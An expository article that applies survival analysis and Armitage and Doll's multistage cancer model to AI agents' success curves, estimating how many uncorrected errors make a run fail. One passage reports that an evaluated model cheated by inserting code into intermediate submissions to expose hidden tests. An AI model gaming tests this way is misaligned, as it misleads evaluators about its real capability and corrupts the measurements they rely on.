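# Inferring from hazard curves how many errors it takes to make an AI agent fail

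## Hazard, task length and the success curves of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model repeatedly run commands, edit files and read the results until it submits an answer. Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, and there are at least two possible explanations. One mistake may be enough to ruin a run, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to make one. Or an agent may still be able to succeed after a mistake or two, and fail only after making several.

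Both explanations make success fall with task length, but they predict differently shaped curves, so the shape might show which is right. Peter Armitage and Richard Doll used similar reasoning in medicine in 1954, when they inferred from the way cancer deaths rise with age that a cancer needs about six or seven cellular changes. For agents, the corresponding quantity is the number of required errors, n, which is how many errors must occur before a run fails. If errors are fatal, meaning that one is enough to make a run fail, then n = 1.

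### Survival and hazard

The whole argument relies on two quantities from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Survival, S(t), is the share of runs that have not failed by time t. Hazard is the chance of failing in the next small interval, given no failure so far. The table shows three imaginary groups of 1,000 runs over three hours, with the hazard for each hour in brackets.

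| | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in hour 1 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Failures in hour 2 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 82 of 820 (10%) |
| Failures in hour 3 | 81 of 810 (10%) | 159 of 882 (18%) | 15 of 738 (2%) |
| Runs left after hour 3 | 729 | 723 | 723 |

The three groups have almost the same survival rate at three hours, so that figure cannot distinguish them, but the way survival falls over the three hours can. In the constant group, the number of failures drops from 100 to 81 while the hazard stays the same, because fewer runs remain to fail.

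For a smooth curve the hazard at time t is the rate at which survival is dropping, divided by the survival that is left:

λ(t) = −S′(t) / S(t)

This is the same as the downward slope of the logarithm of S. Given two points on a survival curve, the average hazard between them is therefore ln(S(a)/S(b)) / (b − a). In the constant group survival is 0.90 after one hour and 0.81 after two, and ln(0.90/0.81) gives 0.105 per hour. (It comes out slightly above 10% because the pool of surviving runs shrinks during the hour as well as at the end of it.)

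If a single error makes a run fail, and an error is equally likely in every minute, the hazard is constant. If a run fails only after several errors, the hazard starts near zero, because hardly any runs have had time to accumulate that many, and then rises.

### Three families of curve

Most of the argument about agents uses one of three formulas. The exponential curve has the same hazard, λ, at every moment:

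S(t) = exp(−λt)

It behaves like radioactive decay: if half the runs survive one hour, a quarter survive two.

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter, κ, which lets the hazard rise or fall steadily:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The parameter s only sets the time scale. The hazard is proportional to t^(κ−1), so it is constant when κ = 1, rises over time when κ > 1 and falls when κ < 1. Doubling the time doubles the hazard when κ = 2 and cuts it by about 29% when κ = 0.5.

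The log-logistic curve has a hazard that always falls in the end:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Half the runs survive to time h, whatever the value of β. The hazard falls throughout if β is at most 1, but rises to a peak and then falls if β is above 1. When β = 2, the peak is at h.

These families can be hard to tell apart near the 50% point. For example, if an exponential curve and a log-logistic curve with β = 1 both pass through 50% at one hour, they give success rates of 84% and 80% respectively at 15 minutes, 6% and 20% at four hours, and almost 0% and 6% at sixteen hours. Choosing between them therefore depends heavily on results from tasks much longer than the ones an agent completes half the time.

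### How METR builds a success curve

Most of the data come from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from one minute to about thirty hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

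A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the longer tasks, and timed its own staff on the single-step tasks. For most tasks, it used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. When there was no usable time, researchers estimated one, as they did for 21 of the HCAST tasks.

Each agent then made about eight runs at each task, and METR scored every run as a pass or a fail. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how far the agent lowered a model's error, and for these METR set the pass mark at the level of human performance. Partial progress on the hardest tasks therefore usually counts as a failure.

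A success curve plots the probability that an agent completes a task against task length. To draw one, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, e^(−β(log h − log t)) equals (t/h)^β, so p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which is the log-logistic survival curve. Its midpoint h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

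This formula comes from item response theory, the part of psychometrics that relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of a question, and METR did not choose it with hazards in mind. No value of β gives a constant hazard. METR's fitted curve will have a falling hazard at long task lengths whatever the data are, so evidence that the hazard really falls has to come from comparing how well different curves fit the underlying results.

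For a single agent, the difference can be slight. Kwa and colleagues give Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which imply a β very close to 1. An exponential curve with the same 50% horizon would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Kwa and colleagues also warn that the horizon of any one model has wide error bars. It is therefore not very surprising that the philosopher Toby Ord infers a constant hazard from results of this kind, while Hamilton, in a rival analysis, infers a falling one.

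The observed success rates are also less smooth than any of the three formulas predicts. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump at one minute, where the single-step tasks stop and HCAST begins. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the straight line in the logistic fit with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises again. If the success curve is read as a survival curve, hazard must fall almost to zero over that range and then rise, which none of the three families allows. A change in the kind of task seems at least as likely to explain this as a change in how agents err.

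### The published horizons

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's second public release, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, to compute horizons for 26 AI systems. Experts supplied the human time for 29% of those tasks because timed attempts were missing or METR judged them invalid.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to the task suite being nearly saturated, meaning that it is almost too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Cotra added that estimates for recent models are also noisier because the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human completion times for those long tasks are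 more often guesses. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The next month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated, for example by slipping code into intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. When METR counted the runs in which it cheated as failures, as it usually does, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. The results are also hard to use for studying errors, because a run that METR fails for cheating may not contain a mistake in the ordinary sense.

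*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's newest round of evaluations. The round adds tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

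Analysis choices also affect these numbers. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, stopped treating the times humans take on tasks as exactly known, the confidence intervals on horizons widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

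If METR had overstated every task length by the same factor, h would be too large by that factor, but β, and so the shape of the curve, would not change. An error that is proportionally larger for longer tasks would change the shape, because it would stretch one end of the time axis more than the other. ErnestScribbler suggests, but cannot test, that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would cause such an error by making long tasks look shorter than they are.

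### Whether a run failed, and when

METR measures task length in human time, so a hazard computed from a success curve is a hazard per hour of human work. METR explicitly rejects the reading that a two-hour horizon means an agent works for two hours before things go wrong. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial. Converting the hazard to a rate per hour of agent running time, or per action, would require knowing how the agent's pace varies with task length, and METR does not report exact agent times.

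The data also contain less than the language of survival suggests, because they don't record when a run went wrong. Each row of the table that Nguyen and Fithian analyse lists only the AI, the task, the run number, whether the run succeeded, and the human time for the task.

The timing of failures therefore has to be inferred by comparing different tasks. Suppose an agent completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 50% of two-hour tasks. If we treat those as two points on a survival curve, 30% of runs fail in the first hour, and 20 of the remaining 70 in every 100, or about 29%, fail in the second, so the hazard looks constant. But nobody observed any run passing the one-hour mark of a two-hour task. The calculation uses the one-hour tasks as stand-ins for the first halves of the two-hour tasks, although they are separate pieces of work, possibly in separate fields.

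An agent with a 50% success rate at some task length can have very different chances on individual tasks of that length. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The success rate at that length therefore depends largely on which tasks are in the suite, and such differences between tasks can change the shape of a success curve on their own.

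Kwa and colleagues sampled 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent built on OpenAI's o1, had the transcripts read, and assigned each failure one cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures and only 2 of o1's, which they take as evidence that newer models adapt better to their mistakes. Abandoning the task too early accounted for 8 of the GPT-4 failures and 16 of o1's. These counts bear more directly on how many errors a failure requires than any success curve does, but they cannot show whether a failure needed two errors, because each run got only one cause. A run with an unworkable plan and a later arithmetic mistake, for example, was counted under one or the other.

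## How Armitage and Doll read a number of stages from a slope, and what the model predicts for agents

Cancer researchers in the early 1950s had a similar gap in their data. They suspected that a cell becomes cancerous only after several changes, but nobody could watch those changes in a patient. They did have death records, which give an age and a cause. Armitage and Doll (1954) worked from these records in *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis*, as others had before them.

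### The sixth-power law

J. C. Fisher and J. H. Hollomon reported in 1951 that deaths from stomach cancer among American women rise with about the sixth power of age between 25 and 74. Nordling (1953), in *A New Theory on the Cancer-inducing Mechanism*, found the same relation for all cancers combined among men in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Norway. Under a sixth-power law, a 60-year-old is 64 times as likely as a 30-year-old to die of cancer in the coming year. Plotting the logarithm of the death rate against the logarithm of age then gives a straight line with a slope of six.

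Fisher and Hollomon thought that a tumour might start growing only once six or seven cancerous cells had formed a colony. Nordling suggested instead that a single cell must collect about seven mutations. If one mutation were enough, cancer would be equally common at every age, apart from a delay while the tumour grows. If it took two, the rate would rise in proportion to age, because the number of cells that already have one mutation grows steadily. If it took three, the rate would rise with the square of age, and if it took seven, with the sixth power.

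Nordling accepted that the theory would be refuted if the cancer rate stopped rising after a certain age. In several countries, the recorded rate fell from about age 70. Nordling replied that these countries attributed many deaths to "senility" or unknown causes, and that adding about a quarter of those deaths to the cancer total restores the usual curve. This may well be right, but it means the theory's best evidence came from the ages at which it was least likely to fail.

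The cell-colony explanation predicts the same age curve as seven successive changes in one cell, so Armitage and Doll rejected it using experiments on carcinogen concentration instead. If a carcinogen has to transform six or seven cells separately, doubling its concentration should multiply the number of cancers by 32 or 64. In experiments, it roughly doubled the number of tumours. Seven successive changes in one cell can give that result, provided that the carcinogen causes only one of them.

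### Seventeen cancers

Armitage and Doll used the death rates for England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, in five-year age groups from 25 to 74. They included every site where cancer had killed more than 1,000 men, or more than 1,000 women, in each of the two years. Counting the sexes separately, this gave 17 types of cancer. For each type, they plotted the death rate against age on logarithmic scales and drew the best-fitting line with a slope of exactly six.

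Nine of the 17 fell fairly close to the line. When Armitage and Doll let the slope vary, they got these values:

| Site | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 6.26 | not included |
| Stomach | 5.91 | 5.27 |
| Colon | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| Rectum | 5.62 | 5.03 |
| Pancreas | 5.76 | 6.48 |

The number of changes is the slope plus one, as explained below, so the table implies between 6.0 and 7.5 changes. Armitage and Doll estimated "6 or 7". Part of the spread is probably noise, since few young people die of these cancers. The standard error of the death rate from stomach cancer in women was 18% at ages 25 to 29, against 2% at 70 to 74. They also suggested that some of the shallower slopes could come from a small group of especially susceptible people who die early, such as those with polyposis coli, an inherited bowel condition.

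The other eight types did not follow the line. They were cancers of the lung, bladder and prostate in men, and of the lung, breast, ovary, cervix and body of the womb in women. Armitage and Doll argued that for these cancers the rate of at least one change varies over a lifetime. Hormone levels alter with age, for example, and smoking had become more common over the previous 50 years. Lung cancer deaths fell short of the line at old ages because the oldest people in 1950 belonged to generations that had smoked less. When Armitage and Doll followed people born in the same five-year period, the shortfall disappeared.

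Armitage and Doll also worked out how the effect of a varying rate depends on which change it applies to. Exposure early in life has a large effect if it causes the first change, because the altered cells then have decades to go through the rest. If it causes the last change, only the current exposure matters. They applied this to penile cancer, which circumcision helps to prevent. If the first of seven changes can happen only while the foreskin is present, men circumcised at about 3, 11 and 26 should have 30%, 77% and 98% of the risk of uncircumcised men. Hospital records gave 0%, 67% and 96%. They thought the close match was largely a coincidence because there were so few patients.

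Allowing the rates to vary lets the theory fit the eight exceptions, but it also makes the theory much harder to refute, because suitable rates can reproduce many curves. Frank (2007), in *Dynamics of Cancer*, warns that "a theory that fits almost any observable pattern explains little" and prefers to test multistage models by comparing groups, such as people with and without an inherited mutation.

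### Why the slope is one less than the number of changes

Suppose a cell becomes cancerous after n changes, which happen at constant rates u₁, u₂, …, uₙ per year. Armitage and Doll's shorter proof has four steps.

1. The probability that a particular change has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−ut), which is almost exactly ut when ut is small. With a rate of 0.1% per year, for example, the probability after 20 years is 1.98%, and the approximation gives 2%.
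2. If the changes are independent and permanent, we can multiply their probabilities. The probability that the first n − 1 have all happened by time t is u₁u₂…uₙ₋₁ × t^(n−1).
3. Those n − 1 changes could have happened in (n − 1)! different orders, all equally likely. If only one order leads to cancer, we divide by (n − 1)!.
4. For the cell to become cancerous in the next short interval dt, the last change must happen in that interval, which has probability uₙdt.

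Multiplying these together gives the hazard:

λ(t) ≈ u₁u₂…uₙ × t^(n−1) / (n − 1)!

(Strictly, this is the rate of failure among all cells, whereas hazard is the rate among cells that have not yet failed. The two are almost equal as long as hardly any cells have failed.) A tissue with N cells has N times this hazard. Taking logarithms gives a straight line:

log λ(t) = constant + (n − 1) log t

The power is n − 1 because n − 1 of the changes can happen at any time before t, while the last one must happen at t.

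The rates and the number of cells affect only the constant, so they move the line up or down without changing its slope. Armitage and Doll could therefore estimate n without knowing how often any of the changes happens, which is why the method seemed so useful. The order of the changes doesn't affect the slope either. Billings, Clifton and colleagues (2022) show in *An Axiomatic and Contextual Review of the Armitage and Doll Model* that the power law still holds if one of the changes is reversible, and that if there are several separate routes to cancer, the power reflects the route with the fewest changes.

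The derivation requires constant rates and changes that are each improbable over the period studied. The second condition matters most for agents. The slope plus one equals n only in the early part of a run, while each required error is still unlikely to have happened. This part of the run is called the rare-error range.

### What the 1954 paper did not establish

Armitage and Doll said they had not proved that cancer has seven stages. Fewer stages would produce the same slope if the rate of one change rises with age. Five changes, for example, are enough for a sixth-power law if one of them happens at a rate proportional to the square of age. Other mechanisms could also produce the curve, as Fisher and Hollomon's proposal had shown. Deaths from cerebral haemorrhage, coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcer rise with age in a similar way, and Armitage and Doll found it hard to believe that all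 these diseases share one mechanism. The law also held only from about age 25 to 74, and a quite different formula might fit if the figures for older people were equally accurate.

Nordling had written of mutations, but Armitage and Doll assumed only that the changes are distinct and stable and happen in a fixed order. Weiss (2004), in *Multistage carcinogenesis*, reports Doll's explanation that they avoided the word "mutation" because experimenters could promote tumours with substances that do not cause mutations. Even a correct count would therefore not have shown what the changes were.

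Summaries soon left out these caveats. By December 1954, Iversen's *Human Cancer and Age* described the theory as requiring six hits on one cell or its descendants. Armitage and Doll moved to a model with only two stages in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (1957).

### Three models with one name

Billings and colleagues found at least three different models in the literature under Armitage and Doll's name. All three follow the same power law at first, but they diverge later.

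| Model | Assumption | Hazard at very late times |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | The hazard is a power of time for ever | Rises without limit |
| Sum of waiting times | Each change can happen only after the one before it | Levels off |
| Ordered maximum | The changes can happen in any order, but only one order causes cancer | Falls to zero |

The Weibull version is the same curve as in the previous section, with κ = n. It models a single event whose rate keeps rising, with no stages, and Frank treats it as a way to describe data without proposing a mechanism.

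In the model that sums waiting times, a cell that has survived for a very long time has probably gone through all the changes but one, so its hazard is close to the rate of the change that remains. If the rates differ, the hazard levels off at the rate of the slowest change. *The multistage model of cancer development* (Ritter, Wilson and colleagues, 2003) gives the final hazard of a tissue as the number of cells multiplied by the smallest rate.

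In the ordered maximum, a cell whose changes happen in the wrong order can never become cancerous, so the longer we wait, the more of the surviving cells are immune. When all the rates are equal, only one cell in n! gets the right order.

Billings and colleagues also prove that no random process can satisfy all the assumptions they attribute to Armitage and Doll. If changes happen independently, some cells will get them in the wrong order. If only one order causes cancer, those cells can never become cancerous, so a person has some chance of never developing cancer. This contradicts the assumption that everyone who lived long enough would develop it. That assumption isn't in the 1954 paper. Billings and colleagues infer it from a paper that Armitage published in 1953 and from remarks that Doll made fifty years later. The 1954 appendix nevertheless mixes two of the models. It first gives each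 change a rate that applies only to cells that have already had the earlier changes, as in the sum of waiting times, and then gives a short proof in which changes can arrive in any order.

The choice among the three models hardly matters for cancer between ages 25 and 74. It matters more at older ages, where all three do badly. Ritter and colleagues describe American data in which cancer incidence falls rapidly above age 80, and prove that the standard multistage model cannot produce such a fall.

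### From cells to runs

Webster (2018), in *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems*, treats Armitage and Doll's model as a special case of a general theory of failure and suggests using that theory beyond medicine, in engineering, project management and disaster risk. The correspondence in the next table is a new derivation, as are the calculations about agents in the rest of this section unless a source is named.

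| Cancer | AI agent |
|---|---|
| A change in a cell | An error that the agent has not corrected |
| A cell and its descendants | One run, with its files, its notes and its conversation history |
| At least a billion cells in a tissue | One run |
| Age | Task length, in human time |
| Death from the cancer | A failing score at the end of the run |
| People of different ages in the same year | Tasks of different lengths |
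| Exposure to a carcinogen | Anything that makes errors more frequent |

When n is 2 or more, a run can contain a latent error, one that is present but has not yet caused failure. For example, an agent might misread the units in a data file and still pass if nothing later depends on them. Several rows of the table fit agents less well than they fit cells.

**Permanence.** *Cancer and ageing in mice and men* describes a model in which changes are never repaired and pass to all of a cell's descendants, but agents do go back and fix errors. Suppose that a run fails only when two errors are present at once, that errors arrive every 30 minutes on average, and that the agent corrects each one after an average of three minutes. The hazard then rises for a few minutes and levels off at about 0.17 per hour. The success curve is almost exponential, as it would be if a single error were fatal. Billings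 and colleagues' result about reversible changes holds only for those first few minutes.

The model assumes that errors are independent, but one error may make the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore lets the hazard at each step depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. It cites repeated runs on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, in which a call that departed from the expected sequence was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point increase in the chance that the next call would too. It also cites a coding agent based on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. That difference could partly reflect harder tasks, on which failed edits are more likely.

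If errors do make further errors more likely, the slope won't reflect all of them. At best, it will indicate how many of the errors are slow to occur. Suppose that a run needs two errors to fail and that the first makes the second ten times as frequent. By the 50% horizon the hazard is practically constant, with a log-log slope below 0.01, because the second error follows so soon after the first. Ritter and colleagues prove the equivalent result for cancer, that sufficiently fast stages do not appreciably affect the incidence rate.

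Treating task length as age requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps when they are the whole task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this a prefix assumption. It is needed because one-hour and two-hour tasks are separate tasks, whereas everyone who dies at 60 was once 50. Armitage and Doll had a milder version of this problem, because the people of different ages they compared in 1950 and 1951 belonged to different generations. For lung cancer, the comparison misled them until they followed each generation separately. METR's data do not allow the same check, since each run has only a final score.

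An agent's opportunities for error may also not grow in proportion to human time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would distort any slope measured there. For example, suppose that opportunities for error grow with the square root of human time. When errors are rare, the hazard is then proportional to t^(n/2 − 1), so if failure required two errors, the hazard would be constant, as if it required only one.

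The number of lines, in the third row of the table, changes the arithmetic more than any other row. For example, a cancer might need seven changes, all with the same rate, and develop in 10% of people over a lifetime. If the tissue has a billion cells, which Ritter and colleagues take as the lower limit, each cell has a lifetime risk of about one in ten billion and goes through only 0.13 changes on average. The log-log slope at the end of life is then 5.9, and adding one gives 6.9, very close to the true number, seven.

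If the tissue had just one cell and the same 10% risk, the changes would have to be frequent enough for almost four of them to occur in a lifetime on average. The slope would then be 2.5, and adding one would give 3.5 stages instead of seven. Frank explains that, in general, when there are few lines of descent, each tends to pass through the early stages over time, and the slope drops because fewer stages remain.

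An agent's run is like a tissue with a single cell. In a person, one cell can fail while nearly all the others are unchanged. But half of all runs fail at the 50% horizon, so errors cannot be rare there.

### What one, two and three required errors predict

Suppose that errors arrive at a constant rate u and that the agent never corrects them. A run then succeeds on a task of length t if fewer than n errors have arrived by then. The number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, so the success curve is

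S(t) = e^(−ut) × [1 + ut + (ut)²/2! + … + (ut)^(n−1)/(n−1)!]

This model treats the time to failure as the sum of n waiting times with equal rates. When n = 1, it reduces to the exponential curve. The table gives its predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per hour (u) | 0.69 | 1.68 | 2.67 |
| Success at 15 minutes | 84% | 93% | 97% |
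| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success at 4 hours | 6.3% | 0.9% | 0.16% |
| Log-log slope of hazard at 15 minutes | 0 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Log-log slope of hazard at 1 hour | 0 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Log-log slope of hazard at 4 hours | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

An agent that can survive an error or two is more reliable on short tasks and less reliable on long ones than an agent with the same horizon whose errors are all fatal. The first agent makes errors more often, so it almost always fails on tasks long enough to contain several.

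Armitage and Doll's rule badly underestimates the number of required errors at these lengths. At the 50% horizon, the slope plus one is 1.37 when n is 2 and 1.64 when n is 3. For two required errors, the exact hazard is u²t/(1 + ut), and its log-log slope is 1/(1 + ut), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. By the one-hour mark, 63% of the runs still going contain one error. One more error makes those runs fail, so they behave like runs in which a single error is fatal.

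A Weibull fit has the same problem. The Weibull curve that matches the table's success rates at 15 minutes and at four hours has κ ≈ 1.5 for two required errors and κ ≈ 1.9 for three. Someone who read κ as the number of errors would therefore infer about two when the true number is three.

Restricting the analysis to very short tasks would avoid the bias but leave few failures to measure. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the slope stays within 0.1 of its starting value only on tasks shorter than about four minutes if n = 2, or about two minutes if n = 3. At those lengths the agent would fail roughly one run in 170 and one in 6,400 respectively, and METR makes about eight runs at each task. A longer horizon increases these limits in proportion, so at twelve hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, they become about 48 and 27 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian found human time to be a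 poor guide to difficulty over most of that range.

Comparing whole curves is more practical. At a quarter of the horizon, about 60 independent runs would be enough to tell an 84% success rate from 93% at two standard errors, and about 190 would be enough to tell 93% from 97%. These numbers hold only if we know the horizon exactly and all tasks of the same length are equally hard, so a real study would need many more runs.

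Published 80% horizons allow a rough check of the same kind. For a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon should be 19 minutes if failure takes one error, 29 if it takes two and 34 if it takes three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of almost exactly an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is below even the one-error prediction. Requiring more errors would lengthen the 80% horizon, so this result counts against accumulating errors, though it comes from a single model with wide error bars.

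When a single error is enough to cause failure (n = 1), the model is the constant-hazard model from Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If failure required two errors, the chance of completing both days' work would be 15%, and if it required three, 10%, because the agent may start Tuesday with latent errors left over from Monday.

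Real agents could easily make both errors that are fatal on their own, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and errors that matter only in combination. The result of Billings and colleagues about several routes to cancer would then apply. On short enough tasks, fatal errors cause most failures and the hazard looks constant, no matter how many failures on longer tasks come from combinations. The log-log slope would start at zero and rise before falling again, and it need not be near a whole number at any point.

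Researchers can also test n without comparing different tasks. In the formula for S(t), the error rate and the task length appear only as the product ut, so doubling the error rate on a fixed task has the same effect as doubling the task's length. If failures are rare to begin with, doubling the error rate should roughly double them when n = 1, quadruple them when n = 2 and increase them eightfold when n = 3. This resembles the dose argument that Armitage and Doll used against the cell-colony theory. It is hard to find an intervention that doubles the rate of every kind of error and does nothing else. If it doubled the rate of only one of the required errors, failures would only double, whatever the value of n.

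Existing results already contradict the ordered maximum's prediction for agents. Under this model, errors cause failure only if they occur in one particular order. A tissue can still develop cancer after one cell gets its changes in the wrong order, because a billion other cells might get them in the right order. A run is like a single cell, so errors in the wrong order would make it permanently safe. Assuming equal rates, this would happen in half of all runs when n = 2 and five-sixths when n = 3. The agent's success rate would then never drop below 50% or 83%, however long the task, but real agents fail almost every run at tasks far beyond their horizon.

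In the other two versions of the model, the hazard is constant if n, the number of required errors, is one, and rises if n is larger. If a success curve implies a falling hazard, no value of n can explain it. The explanation would have to be that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, that errors become less frequent as a run goes on, or that human time is the wrong time scale.

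## The case that one fatal error is enough

In May 2025, two months after METR published its first success curves, Toby Ord offered a simple explanation for them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* treats a task as a chain of subtasks and assumes that an agent which fails any subtask fails the whole task. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each subtask then has a 90% chance of passing two in a row, a 60% chance of passing ten and a 36% chance of passing twenty. The success rate falls exponentially as the chain gets longer, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon.

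On an exponential curve, the chance of surviving a + b minutes is always the chance of surviving a minutes times the chance of surviving b minutes. The chance of completing a 60-minute task is therefore the same whether we treat it as six 10-minute tasks or as one 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. A constant hazard also means that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far it has got, which Ord thought would be surprising in something that reasons.

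If one fatal error is enough, the multistage model has n = 1 and the power of t in Armitage and Doll's hazard is zero, so the hazard is constant. Inferring from a constant hazard that one error is enough is less secure, because failures that need two errors can also produce an almost constant hazard, as the previous section showed.

### The horizon ratios

The half-life h determines the whole curve, S(t) = 2^(−t/h). To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, we set S(t) equal to p and solve for t:

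t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. The table shows these horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, along with the corresponding figures for two and three required errors from the model in the previous section.

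| Success rate | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 29 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 5.3 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 1.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes |

The 99% horizon would distinguish the three cases far better than the 80% horizon, but it is much harder to measure because only one run in a hundred fails at that task length.

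Ord combined the ratios with METR's finding that horizons double every seven months. On that trend, the 80% horizon should reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after the 50% horizon. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another two years, or about one year if horizons now double every 3.6 months.

### How well the half-life fitted

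Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is somewhat shorter than a constant hazard predicts, but Ord considered the gap within the margin of error. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. The exponential curves fitted better than METR's log-logistic curves for some agents and worse for others, and about equally well overall. Ord did not compare the fits formally, but said that someone should.

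The fits were roughly equal, and Ord preferred the exponential because it has one free parameter instead of two and because any other curve requires a reason for the hazard to change. This is a fair argument for starting with the exponential, but better data could easily outweigh it. In February 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's conclusion that agents' hazards probably fall.

METR found that 50% and 80% horizons double at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. A constant hazard that halves every seven months would produce this, but the result doesn't favour the constant-hazard model over others. Ord later pointed out that a hazard of any shape would produce it too, as long as the hazard shrinks by the same factor at every point.

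The model fitted people worse than it fitted agents. On METR's tasks, people succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% at twelve hours. The actual rate there was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at going back to fix a failed subtask, which would be an important difference from AI agents. But the human curve also averages people of different ability, and such an average falls more slowly than an exponential even if each person has a constant hazard. (Ord noted that tasks of unequal difficulty could have the same effect on the curves for agents.)

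### What the chain assumes

The chain argument requires every subtask to be necessary, so that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The subtasks must also be independent. If completing the first half of a task makes an agent more likely to complete the second, success falls more slowly with task length than the model predicts. The subtasks needn't be equally hard, provided that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulty as short ones.

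A constant hazard doesn't imply that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes, though Ord also took it as a sign of this. Suppose one agent makes four errors an hour and repairs three-quarters of them before they do any harm, while another makes one error an hour and never repairs any. Both have the same constant hazard and the same success curve. The model does rule out a repair rate that changes during a run. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and found that in 71% of successful runs the agent had recovered from at least one error. A "fatal" error in Ord's sense must therefore be one that the agent doesn't repair.

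The argument also assumes that the number of subtasks grows in proportion to human time. A variant counts subtasks instead of minutes, and treats human time as a rough proxy because longer tasks usually contain more subtasks. An agent that fails 1% of subtasks has a 50% horizon of 69 subtasks and a 99% horizon of one, which gives Ord's ratio of about seventy. If long tasks involve more repetition or offer more alternative routes, they contain fewer distinct obstacles per hour than short tasks, and the hazard per hour will appear to fall even though the hazard per subtask is constant.

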